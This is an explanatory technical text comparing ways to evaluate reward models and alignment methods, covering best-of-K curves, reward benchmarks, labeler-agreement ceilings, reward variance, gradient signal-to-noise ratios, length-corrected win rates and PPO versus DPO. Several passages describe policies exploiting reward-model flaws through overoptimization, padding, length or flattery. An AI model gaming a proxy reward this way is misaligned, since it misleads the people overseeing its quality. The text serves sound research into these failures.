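Suppose that 40% of a model's responses to a prompt are correct. At K = 1 there is only one response to select, so the curve starts at 40%. A perfect reward model would select a correct response whenever the sample contained one, which happens about 87% of the time at K = 4 and 98% at K = 8. A real reward model's curve lies below that. It flattens early if extra samples stop helping, and falls if larger samples contain wrong answers that the reward model overrates, which is overoptimization on a small scale. Frick and colleagues saw falling curves for many reward models on the coding test.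 They summarize each curve by its highest point, its end point at K = 32 and its average squared distance from perfect selection.

Dedicated reward models had pairwise accuracies from 44% to 74% on the same coding test, so some did worse than random guessing. A baseline that always picks the longer answer got 31%.

Best-of-K curves only cover mild optimization. The best-of-n formula gives a drift of at most 2.5 nats at K = 32. Frick and colleagues consider this similar to the drift in PPO training, but the PPO runs in the DPO paper's film-review experiment had targets of 3 to 12 nats. A reward model whose curve is still rising at K = 32 could fail later in training.

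Another benchmark, RMB, covers more kinds of use, with 25,845 test items from 49 practical scenarios according to *Reason Only When Needed* (2026). But language models decided which of its responses were better, so a high score partly measures agreement with those judges. RM-Bench reuses RewardBench's prompts and varies the style and length of the responses to find reward models that score a polished wrong answer above a plain right one.

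The choice of benchmark matters, because RewardBench 2 and PPE's human votes can both identify a broken reward model but often rank decent ones differently. Malik and colleagues scored 17 of their reward models on several benchmarks and found that RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.95 with PPE's correctness accuracy and at 0.89 with its human votes. But the 17 include three that the researchers deliberately trained on reversed labels, and these score badly on every benchmark. Without those three, the published scores give a correlation of only about 0.46 between RewardBench 2 and the human votes.

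### A ceiling set by disagreement

A reward model's 68% accuracy on human votes is less poor than it sounds, because voters disagree and no model could reach 100%. If 80 out of 100 people prefer response A to response B, a perfect reward model scores A higher but fails to match a randomly chosen voter 20% of the time.

Agreement rates between labelers can be used to estimate the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy. If a share p of labelers prefers the more popular response in every pair, two random labelers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and no reward model can match individual labels more often than p. This puts the ceiling at about 84% for InstructGPT's training labelers. OpenAI's summarization researchers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with the company's crowdworkers about 63% of the time. If Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers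 were equally noisy, their ceiling would be about 75%. These ceilings are rough estimates because real pairs vary in difficulty.

PPE has only one vote per comparison, so nobody can calculate the best possible score from the dataset. The leading judges score 68.6%, which might be close to that maximum or 15 points below it.

A reward model trained on labels with random mistakes can still learn the right ranking if it sees enough pairs, because the mistakes partly cancel out. Systematic mistakes, such as a habit of choosing the longer answer, don't cancel out, and a test set from the same labelers won't reveal them.

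Benchmark designers can raise the ceiling on scores by dropping contested items. *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for judging text and images together, keeps only pairs on which human experts strongly agreed. People score above 90% on it, and top AI judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 66–75%, so disagreement between people can't explain most of the judges' errors. For RewardBench 2's factuality domain, the researchers labelled responses with GPT-4o, asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to pick the most accurate response in each set of four, and discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it may remove the hard cases where a reward model is most likely to fail. If both models missed an error, the wrong label would stay in the benchmark.

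Some disagreements are about values rather than accuracy. In one of RewardBench 2's safety examples, a user asks how to build a homemade tattoo gun, and the correct answer is to refuse. Many people would prefer instructions with safety advice. Malik and colleagues left out the most disputed categories of request, but a reward model can still lose points on the benchmark for matching the preferences of a different group of reasonable people. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) instead tests whether reward models can follow a particular person's preferences. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, didn't exceed 76% in any domain, and the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 scored between 67% and 72%.

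### Responses outside the benchmark

A reward model's accuracy is measured on the responses in the test, but the policy will write different ones, and training will push it towards responses that the reward model scores highly. A reward model with 95% accuracy on benchmark responses might be much less accurate on these. Best-of-K curves reduce the problem by using many responses from one model, but that model is still someone else's, and it has not had any preference training with the reward model in question.

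A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark can transfer badly to other tasks. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested Skywork-Reward-V2, the leading model in RewardBench 2's paper, on chatbots that store facts about a user and retrieve them later. People compared 291 pairs of responses. In each pair, one response used the retrieved memories, and people preferred it 45% of the time, so always choosing the other response would have been right 55% of the time. With the memories in its input, Skywork-Reward-V2 was right only 52.9% of the time and chose the response that used them 81% of the time. Without the memories in its input, it chose that response 20% of the time and its accuracy rose to 58.8%. The reward model seems to have favored any use of the memories, whether or not people found it helpful.

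A reward model can rank responses poorly even when the setting isn't that unusual. Chen and colleagues list results on IF-RewardBench, which tests how well a judge ranks several responses by how closely they follow instructions. Skywork-Reward-V2's rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.13 with the correct ones, which means it put about 57% of pairs in the right order if there were no ties. *Skill-RM*'s system scored less than one point higher than Skywork-Reward-V2 on RewardBench 2, but its correlation on IF-RewardBench was 0.52, or about 76% of pairs in the right order.

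Reward models also give slightly higher scores to text from the language model they were trained from. Malik and colleagues had reward models from three families rank eight chatbots' answers to 977 prompts. Each family ranked answers from related chatbots higher than the other families did, so they drew RewardBench 2's responses from a wide range of models. This bias could also affect a comparison of methods, since a policy that writes more like the reward model's base model may get extra reward for it.

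### Equal accuracy, unequal gaps

A prompt might have 100 possible responses, with true values from 1 to 100. Suppose a reward model gives 99 of them exactly their true value but scores the worst one at 500. It orders 98% of all pairs correctly, which is excellent accuracy. But if the policy is equally likely to write any of the responses, best-of-64 sampling will return the worst one about 47% of the time, because it gets the highest score whenever it is among the samples. PPO would gradually make it more likely. This error lowers accuracy by the same amount as 99 misorderings of nearly equal responses.

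The size of the gap between scores matters even when a reward model ranks answers perfectly. A model that scores a good answer 0.01 points above a bad one has the same accuracy as a model that scores it 3 points above. But the policy that maximizes reward minus drift would be very different in the two cases, and a narrow spread of scores (low reward variance) can slow training.

RewardBench 2's Ties domain is an attempt to test gaps directly. One of its prompts is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers. Part of the score is for ranking every right answer above every wrong one. The rest depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the best- and worst-scored right answers. Here are scores from two imaginary reward models:

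| | Red | Green | Blue | Brown (wrong) | Spread among right answers | Gap between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model X | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Reward model Y | 5.0 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

Both put the answers in an acceptable order, but only X passes the second part. A policy trained with Y would gain 3 points by switching from blue to red and only 0.5 by switching from brown to blue, so it would have a stronger incentive to say "red" every time than to stop giving wrong answers. Ties covers only short questions with clear answers, so a good score doesn't show that the gaps are sensible for a long letter or a piece of advice.

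Reinforcement learning has more general ways to compare two reward functions without training a policy. One is EPIC, introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020). EPIC first removes differences that can't affect which policy is best. For a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt, this amounts to subtracting each prompt's average score. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two sets of scores and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for opposite ones. In the example with 100 responses, the correlation is 0.38 and the distance is 0.56, so EPIC detects the error, which accuracy barely reflects.

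Skalse and colleagues proposed a related family of distances in *STARC* (2023). These also remove irrelevant differences and rescale the rewards, but a small STARC distance, unlike a small EPIC distance, provably limits how much true reward a policy can lose when a team optimizes the wrong reward function.

Both methods need a numerical score from each reward function for the same responses. Human preference data doesn't supply one, since a label records only that someone chose A over B, not how much better A was. A researcher can calculate the distance between a proxy and a gold reward model, but that distance could be small because both models make the same mistakes.

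## The view that the strength of the training signal matters

A reward model can rank responses perfectly and still be nearly useless for training if it gives them almost equal scores. PPO and similar methods learn by comparing responses that the policy itself writes, so when those scores barely differ, the policy has very little to learn from. Researchers who stress this point want evidence that the reward model scores the policy's own responses clearly differently, and that random error doesn't dominate the updates.

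Papers describe both properties as a strong signal, but reward variance measures the first and the gradient signal-to-noise ratio measures the second.

### Why low variance flattens the objective

Researchers measure reward variance on a prompt by sampling many responses from the policy, scoring them, and averaging the squared distance of each score from the mean. This equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly drawn responses.

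In the landlord example, suppose the policy can write only two responses, A, which is useful, and B. Training raises the expected reward by increasing a logit, a number inside the network that makes A more likely as it grows. The slope of the expected reward is the rate at which it rises with that logit. If p is the probability of A, the slope is p(1 − p) times the score gap between A and B, and the reward variance is p(1 − p) times the gap squared.

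| Probability of A | Score gap between A and B | Reward variance | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.000025 | 0.0025 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

With a gap of 0.01, the objective is a hundred times flatter than with a gap of 1, although the reward model ranks A and B correctly in both cases. In the last row, the objective is flat because the policy almost never generates the better response, even though the reward model separates the two well. Reward variance therefore depends on the policy as well as the reward model, and no benchmark that uses other models' responses can measure it.

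### A bound on training time

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a lower limit on how long training takes. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the average is over the training prompts and the variance is that of the policy before training. Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time, and cutting it to a thousandth multiplies it by ten. The limit applies to the gold reward as well as the proxy reward. It also depends on β, the length of the responses and the network.

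The researchers showed that the small slope at the start can't quickly become steeper. The higher derivatives of the objective are small too, so the policy starts in the middle of a wide, flat region. Without this result, a small initial slope wouldn't prove much. Their proof assumes very small steps and exact gradients, so low variance would slow training even without sampling error.

A second theorem compares an accurate reward model with an inaccurate one. Suppose a prompt has 100 possible responses. Reward model X ranks all of them correctly but gives them scores between 0 and 0.001. Reward model Y gives the best response a score of 1 and the other 99 scores close to 0, in reverse order of quality. Y orders only 99 of the 4,950 pairs correctly, an accuracy of 2%. Yet a policy trained with Y soon settles on the best response, if it already produces that response fairly often, while a policy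 trained with X hardly changes. Y's mistakes are harmless because they concern responses that the policy stops producing.

This proof assumes that each response's probability can be adjusted separately, which isn't true of a neural network. A real reward model with 2% accuracy would also be unlikely to get the top response right. Razin and colleagues show that at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly. They don't claim that accurate reward models train policies badly.

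The argument also depends on the alignment method. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it, however small the gaps between scores.

### An experiment with six reward models

The same team tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model that they had first trained to follow instructions. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward. They then trained five new reward models on preference pairs labelled by ArmoRM, varying the share of training prompts whose responses came from the Pythia policy. The other responses came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' responses. The sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores divided by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which doesn't change how it ranks the responses to any prompt.

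To put the reward models on one scale, the researchers divided each model's scores by their standard deviation over 5,000 responses to 500 prompts.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with policy responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
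| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Shrunken ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (gold reward) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

On this scale, the total variance of the scores is 1, so the reward variance is roughly the share that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. For ArmoRM, that share is only about a quarter. The rest comes from some prompts getting higher scores than others, which doesn't help a policy choose between responses.

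The researchers used RLOO, a method similar to GRPO, to train the policy three times with each reward model, for six epochs. Training on the shrunken ArmoRM raised the gold reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate models with higher variance. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the proxies even raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself. That advantage was temporary. With long enough training on a proxy, the gold reward levels off sooner and can start to fall.

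After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the gain in gold reward. Accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28 with the gold gain. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gold gain, at 0.94.

These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which was built to be perfectly accurate and slow, and this lowers the correlation for accuracy. The link between variance and gold reward was also much weaker in the team's four other versions of the experiment, which used the smaller Pythia-1B and changed the fine-tuning data, the gold model or how scores were scaled. In those versions, variance correlated at 0.66 to 0.94 with the gain in training reward but at only 0.26 to 0.41 with the gain in gold reward. Variance therefore predicts well how fast the proxy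 reward will rise, but on its own it is a poor predictor of how fast the policy will improve.

Which reward model looks best also depends on whether gold reward is plotted against training time or KL divergence. The high-variance models had higher gold reward early in training, but the accurate ones usually reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence from the reference model. Someone who compares policies at equal KL divergence could therefore choose a different reward model from someone with a fixed training budget.

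### Public reward models

In a further experiment, the researchers took four publicly available reward models and used each to train several policies. The results for Pythia-1B show how variance can mislead:

| Reward model | Score on the original RewardBench | Reward variance | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.528 | 0.272 | 0.148 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.405 | 0.322 | 0.176 |
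| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.544 | 0.457 | 0.173 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.549 | 0.474 | 0.108 |

RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance and produced the largest gain in proxy reward but the smallest gain in gold reward. In repeat tests on five more policies, it had the highest variance and the largest proxy gain every time, but never the largest gold gain. It was also the least accurate of the four reward models on the policies' own responses.

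Razin and colleagues also conclude that different policies need different reward models. For the three policies with about 1 billion parameters, a different reward model produced the largest gold gain each time, although the winning margin on Pythia-1B was smaller than the variation between runs. For the three policies with about 3 billion parameters, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B came first each time, once by a negligible margin. It also had the highest RewardBench score, so choosing a reward model by that score would have worked well for the larger policies.

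### The gradient signal-to-noise ratio

The proof about low variance assumes exact gradients, but real training estimates them from a few sampled responses. The gradient signal-to-noise ratio measures how reliable those estimates are.

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED-RL*, studied the ratio in mathematical reasoning, where a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. They define the ratio with squares, so a value of 4 means that the true update is twice as large as its typical error. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the reward variance is p(1 − p). For p below 25% or above 75%, and at least three sampled responses, they give this limit:

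gradient signal-to-noise ratio < 4N × p(1 − p)

where N is the number of responses. With 16 responses and a 5% success rate, the ratio is below 3.0. At a 1% success rate, it is below 0.63, so the typical error is larger than the true update. The reason is easy to see in this case. About 85% of the time, all 16 answers are wrong and the policy learns nothing from the problem. In most of the remaining cases, the update depends on a single lucky answer and reinforces whatever else that answer happened to contain.

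The team's method, SPEED, generates four to eight answers to each problem and drops the problem if all are right or all are wrong. It generates the remaining answers only for the problems it keeps. Many problems are unsuitable at any given time. For example, a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed all 50 attempts on about a third of 1,000 problems from one training set. Zhang and colleagues reported that SPEED made training two to six times faster. But in September 2025 they added a notice that they were investigating an issue in the preprint and that its results and conclusions might change.

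With right-or-wrong rewards, the reward variance and the signal-to-noise ratio both fall as a problem becomes too hard or too easy, but they are different quantities. Sampling 64 responses instead of 16 roughly quadruples the squared ratio without changing the reward variance. Multiplying every reward by 10 makes the variance 100 times larger but doesn't change the ratio, because it scales the true update and the error equally.

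### Rewards that vary by chance

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, studied language models that act over several turns, for example to solve puzzles or shop on a simulated website. They wanted to explain why such agents sometimes drift into stock reasoning that barely responds to the task. Their account includes a limit on the gradient signal-to-noise ratio, this time without squares:

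gradient signal-to-noise ratio ≤ √G × (standard deviation of reward) / σ

G is the number of sampled attempts at a task, and σ is the noise, which here means only the standard deviation of the reward across repeats of the same response to the same prompt. The reward varies this way in FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses slippery ice and may slide in a direction it didn't choose.

The standard deviation at the top of the formula includes this noise, so it can never be smaller than σ, and the limit can never fall below √G. On a task where every response is equally good, the true ratio is zero, but with eight attempts the formula still allows 2.83. The paper's own proof supports a stricter limit. Chance variation averages out to zero and adds nothing to the true update, so the top of the formula needs only S, the standard deviation of the responses' average rewards. With G = 8 and σ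 = 0.4, the two versions give:

| Real spread between responses (S) | Standard deviation including noise | Limit in the paper | Stricter limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 2.83 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 2.92 | 0.71 |
| 0.4 | 0.57 | 4.00 | 2.83 |

When the real spread is 0.1, the error is larger than the true update. Raising the stricter limit from 0.71 to 2.83 would take 128 attempts instead of eight.

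Neither version is useful for an ordinary reward model, which always gives the same response the same score, so σ is zero and the limit is infinite. The updates still vary with the responses the policy happens to generate, but the formula doesn't include that error. The formula is more relevant to games with an element of chance, or to a language-model judge that can give different verdicts on the same response.

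*RAGEN-2* also uses "signal-to-noise ratio" for a second quantity, which counts the pull of the KL penalty and a similar term for randomness as noise. Multiplying every reward by 10 would improve this ratio, but only by weakening the penalties relative to the reward, much as lowering β does.

The researchers propose training only on the prompts with the highest reward variance. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, they sorted prompts into quarters by variance and trained a separate 3-billion-parameter model on each. From the highest quarter to the lowest, the success rates were 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%. In a broader comparison, filtering raised the average success rate for every model and training method they tried, although some individual results got worse.

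On FrozenLake, filtering helped less as the researchers made the ice more slippery, and it stopped helping once 80% or more of the movement was random. At that point, high reward variance mostly meant that some attempts had been lucky. Wang and colleagues therefore warn that reward variance is a less reliable guide when rewards are sparse or noisy.

*SPEED-RL* and *RAGEN-2* study reasoning or agent tasks, in which a program or a game usually supplies the reward. Their results are evidence about how efficiently a policy learns from a given reward. Neither paper tests reward models trained on human preferences, whose rewards may be wrong.

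### Signal strength in preference pairs

DPO trains directly on preference pairs, so the equivalent concern is whether the pairs are informative. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) propose a measure for each prompt called preference variance. They sample several responses from the policy, score them with an external reward model, and convert every score gap into a preference probability with the Bradley-Terry formula. Preference variance is the variance of these probabilities, which always average 50%.

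Three responses with scores of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 give probabilities close to 50% and a preference variance of about 0.001. Scores of 0, 2 and 4 give a variance of about 0.17, out of a maximum of 0.25. "Are you an AI assistant?" is one of the paper's examples of a prompt with low preference variance, because most answers to it are similar. A request for help with hacking a computer has high preference variance, because some responses comply and others refuse.

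The researchers prove that the size of DPO's update on a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of its preference variance. This variance is calculated with probabilities from DPO's implicit reward, not from the external reward model, which makes the theorem hard to apply at the start of training. The policy is then identical to the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and so is the preference variance, yet DPO does learn from human labels. A second theorem links the update to the external reward model's scores, but only by adding error terms that may be large.

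The case for the measure therefore depends mostly on experiments. Guo and colleagues found that training on prompts with high preference variance produced better models than training on randomly chosen prompts, as measured by two chatbot benchmarks. With UltraFeedback's original labels, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest preference variance produced a better model than training on the full dataset. Selecting prompts this way also worked better than selecting them by the gap between two responses' rewards, even when the reward model had only 1 billion parameters.

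Another measure, the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM), applies to a single pair of responses. It rises with the gap between their rewards and falls with how much the two texts differ. If two answers are identical except that one gets a date wrong, the only difference between them is the error the policy should learn to avoid. If the better answer is also longer, friendlier and in bullet points, the reward gap may be the same, but DPO will make all of those features more likely. In DCRM, "noise" means differences between the texts that are unrelated to quality, not random error in a gradient or a reward.

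### Larger numbers and cleaner signals

Even if low variance slows training, multiplying the scores by a constant such as 10 may not help. Razin and colleagues tried rescaling in preliminary experiments, and it didn't change the trends. They explain that a larger scale also amplifies the error in the estimated gradient. A single multiplier also can't repair a reward model like their shrunken ArmoRM, which separates responses on half of the prompts but not on the rest, because the multiplier enlarges the useful scores by the same factor as the useless ones.

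In one version of the experiment, the team rescaled all six reward models to have the same average variance on the training prompts. Training with the models that had lower variance on the original scale still tended to produce smaller gains in training reward. Researchers who report higher reward variance should therefore state how they scaled the scores, because multiplying scores by a number greater than one raises their variance.

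Reward model errors can also raise the variance. In the previous section's example, 100 responses had true values from 1 to 100, and the reward model scored them all correctly except the worst, which it scored 500. If the policy is equally likely to write any of them, that mistake raises the reward variance from 833 to about 2,800. By this measure the signal is more than three times as strong, although the worst response now gets the highest reward.

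The gradient signal-to-noise ratio has a similar weakness, because its "signal" is the update that would raise the proxy reward. For example, a reward model that gives one point for every hundred words would score the same response identically every time and clearly separate short answers from long ones. A policy trained on it would quickly and steadily learn to write long answers. Real reward models have milder versions of this fault.

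This kind of consistent error is bias, and unlike noise, it doesn't average out with more samples. Suppose that adding a paragraph of padding makes answers worse by 0.1 points on average, but the reward model scores padded answers 0.3 points higher, with a random error of 1 point in each comparison. With 16 comparisons, the average has a typical error of 0.25, so the apparent benefit of 0.3 is barely distinguishable from chance. With 1,600 comparisons, the typical error is 0.025, and the benefit looks certain. The larger sample improves the signal-to-noise ratio tenfold and makes training more likely to add the padding.

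Signal strength still matters. A policy can't benefit from a correct reward if its updates are mostly random, and a team with a fixed budget may have to stop before a slow method catches up. But the signal-to-noise ratio affects the speed and stability of learning, which are separate from the goal. *SPEED-RL* illustrates this with a theorem about its filter, which drops problems that are too easy or too hard. The filter changes how much weight each problem gets during training, but the best possible policy is still one that solves every problem.

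A method that improves the gradient signal-to-noise ratio should reach the same reward in fewer steps or with fewer sampled responses. A fair test therefore compares methods at equal compute, including the compute used to generate responses that a filter then discarded. If the slower method reaches the same reward with longer training, the faster one has saved compute without producing a better-aligned model.

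## The view that only results outside the reward model count

A policy can reach a high reward quickly, with an accurate reward model and a low-noise gradient, and still write answers that people like less than those it wrote before training. Some researchers therefore rank alignment methods only by evidence that wasn't used in training. They ask independent judges which model's answers are better, or they test the trained models on tasks whose answers a program can check.

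Results outside the reward model avoid scoring a method with the same model it was trained to satisfy. They also allow comparisons between very different methods, since a judge can read PPO's and DPO's answers side by side. They don't show whether a poor result comes from a weak optimizer or a faulty reward model, but a team that adopts a method gets the result of the whole procedure. DPO, for example, has no separate reward model that a team could repair on its own.

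### Win rates and ratings

A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's response to another's. It is easier to interpret than a reward because it has a natural midpoint of 50%, which is what a model gets when compared with itself. But it depends on the prompts, the judge and the opponent. The same model might win 80% of comparisons with a weak opponent and 30% with a strong one.

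Ratings put many models on one scale. Chatbot Arena, the voting website that supplied PPE's human comparisons, converts its head-to-head votes into Elo ratings, which come from chess. A lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to an expected win rate of 64%, and a lead of 400 points to 91%. These win rates again follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with one point of reward equal to about 174 Elo points.

Live voting is too expensive for a team testing a new version every day, so most papers use a language model as the judge. A popular example is AlpacaEval, described in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). The tested model and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo receives both answers in random order and outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

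### Correcting for length

This judge favors long answers. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own normal answers was 64.3%. When they told it to be concise, its win rate was 22.9%.

Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models wrote answers of the same length. They fit a regression to the judge's verdicts:

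log-odds of winning = model term + length term + instruction term

The model term represents the general difference in quality, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The length term is a coefficient times tanh(d), where d is the difference in length divided by its standard deviation. Tanh levels off, so a very long answer gains little more than a long one. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate.

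For example, a model might write answers as good as the baseline's but one standard deviation longer. With a length coefficient of 1 and the other terms at zero, its log-odds of winning are tanh(1), or 0.76, which gives a win rate of 68%. Setting the length term to zero lowers the win rate to 50%.

AlpacaEval's length correction narrowed the baseline model's range of win rates from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. But Claude 2.1 still gained 5 points from an instruction to be detailed, compared with almost 9 before the correction. The correction also covers only length, so any bias the judge has toward lists or a confident tone remains. And if some long answers won because they contained more useful information, the correction may remove part of that advantage.

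Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2*, a post from around April 2024, criticizes preference training for raising AlpacaEval scores without comparable gains on Chatbot Arena. Some papers reported that 7-billion-parameter models had beaten GPT-4, which the post dismisses as impossible. A judge that is independent of the reward model can still give high scores to the same kinds of responses.

### Higher mean reward, lower win rate

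A gap in mean reward doesn't determine the win rate, and the two can even favor different methods when the judge follows the reward model exactly. Suppose method A scores 4 points higher than method B on 20% of prompts and half a point lower on the rest:

| Share of prompts | A's score minus B's | Predicted chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +4.0 | 98.2% |
| 80% | −0.5 | 37.8% |
| Average over all prompts | +0.4 | 49.8% |

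A has the higher mean reward, but B is slightly more likely to win a comparison. The Bradley-Terry formula levels off for large reward gaps, so a wide margin adds little to A's win rate. Doubling A's gain to 8 points on the first group of prompts would triple the difference in mean reward, from 0.4 to 1.2, but raise the win rate only to 50.2%. With a judge who always picks the higher-scoring answer, A's win rate would be just 20%.

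Whether the mean reward or the win rate is more useful depends on what the 4 points represent. If B gives dangerous medical advice on those prompts, they should count heavily, as they do in the mean reward. If the reward model has overrated A's bulleted lists, the win rate limits the effect of that error, because no prompt can contribute more than one win.

### The argument for win rate

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that everything in preference learning "should be understood through win rate". They start from the contents of preference data (prompts, pairs of responses and labels) and set two conditions that a way of scoring a model must meet to respect that data.

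The first condition applies to the simplest case, with one prompt, one response from the model and one from an opponent. The model's score must rise with the probability that the judge prefers its response. The second condition is that a mixture's score must be the weighted average of its parts' scores. For example, a model that behaves like model X 30% of the time and like model Y 70% of the time must score 30% of X's score plus 70% of Y's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and mixtures of opponents.

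Together these conditions allow only one family of measures. The first condition requires the score in each simple case to be h(P), where P is the probability of winning and h is some increasing function. Any evaluation is a mixture of simple cases, so by the second condition the total score must be the average of h(P) over those cases, weighted by how often each occurs. If h(P) = P, this is the ordinary win rate.

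The family includes more measures than the paper's slogan suggests. If h converts a probability into log-odds and the Bradley-Terry formula holds, the average is the model's mean reward minus the opponent's. Both averages in the table above therefore satisfy the conditions, and the proof gives no reason to prefer either one. They differ in how much large wins count. In log-odds, raising a 98.2% chance of winning to 99.8% counts as much as raising a 50% chance to 90%.

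Zhang and Ranganath also prove that under the Bradley-Terry formula, without a penalty for drift, the same policy is best for every choice of h and every opponent. The two measures can disagree about real policies because those are not as good as this best policy.

Mean reward loses this justification when the formula is wrong. If judges prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the formula implies that they prefer A to C about 78% of the time, but real judges may not. Win rate doesn't depend on the formula, but when the formula is wrong, the ranking of several models by win rate can change with the opponent they are compared against.

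The condition on averages is also open to dispute, because it excludes any measure that gives extra weight to the worst results. Two models might both win 60% of comparisons even if one loses almost every comparison about medicine. A hospital would care about that difference, but an average over all prompts doesn't show it. The argument also covers only preference data, so it gives no reason to ignore a test of whether a program runs. And it takes the judge's preferences as given, even if they reward flattery.

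### Training metrics as substitutes

Win rates take time to collect, so researchers may be tempted to rely on numbers from the training run. One is the policy's ranking accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. This differs from the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward, which compares changes in probability.

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), Chen, Malladi and colleagues measured ranking accuracy for several well-known open models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO. Most scored below 60% on common preference datasets. On one dataset, four models scored only 40–42%. This is partly because longer texts usually have a lower total probability, and people often prefer longer responses. After the researchers adjusted for length, the scores rose to 53–54%,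 still close to chance.

The team traced much of the problem to the reference model, whose existing preferences DPO has to overcome. If the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability 20 nats higher, training must shift the pair by more than 20 nats before the policy ranks it correctly. With β at 0.1, that means reducing the loss on the pair from 0.69 to below 0.13. A shift of 10 nats would more than halve the loss, to 0.31, but the ranking would still be wrong. When the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO, it had corrected fewer than 10% of its initial ranking errors by the time the loss on held-out pairs was lowest.

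These models can write good answers despite low ranking accuracy, because a policy may rarely write either response in a pair, and people only see what it does write. Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with win rate by having GPT-4 judge 500 of the policy's responses at different stages of training. Both measures rose at first, but later win rate fell while ranking accuracy and the loss on test pairs kept improving. A team that chose its final model by ranking accuracy or test loss would have missed a better one.

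DPO's loss doesn't register probability that moves to bad responses outside its pairs, so Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing DPO checkpoints by win rate.

Training metrics can still be useful. In the same paper, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B with PPO on many versions of the win-rate objective, and a lower training loss generally went with a higher win rate. The source of the reward predicted win rate less well. In one set of runs, they replaced the learned reward model with the judge that later decided the win rates. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the policies trained with the learned reward model won 55–70% of comparisons with the starting model, depending on β, while those trained with the judge won only 42–55%. The researchers attribute such results to difficulties in optimization, which a good reward can't prevent.

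### PPO against DPO

The long argument over PPO and DPO shows how much a ranking can depend on the measure used. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, compared the two methods on dialogue, safety and programming. They also tested iterative DPO, which generates new responses, labels them and trains again.

| Yardstick | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
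| Dialogue: score from a reward model not used in training | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Dialogue: GPT-4 prefers the answer to the dataset's preferred one | 55% | 55% | 57% |
| Safety data: share of safe responses | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Safety data: helpfulness score | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| CodeContests: programming problems solved | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

PPO and DPO are nearly tied when GPT-4 compares their responses with the dataset's. On competitive programming, PPO solves more than a fifth of the problems and DPO solves none. The model solved 15.2% before either kind of training, so DPO eliminated an ability that the dialogue tests couldn't detect. Iterative DPO matches PPO on safety but is much less helpful.

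GPT-4 also compared PPO's and DPO's dialogue answers directly. It preferred PPO's in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, and called the rest ties. PPO's win rate is 56% if a tie counts as half a win and 58% if ties are excluded, so papers need to state how they count ties.

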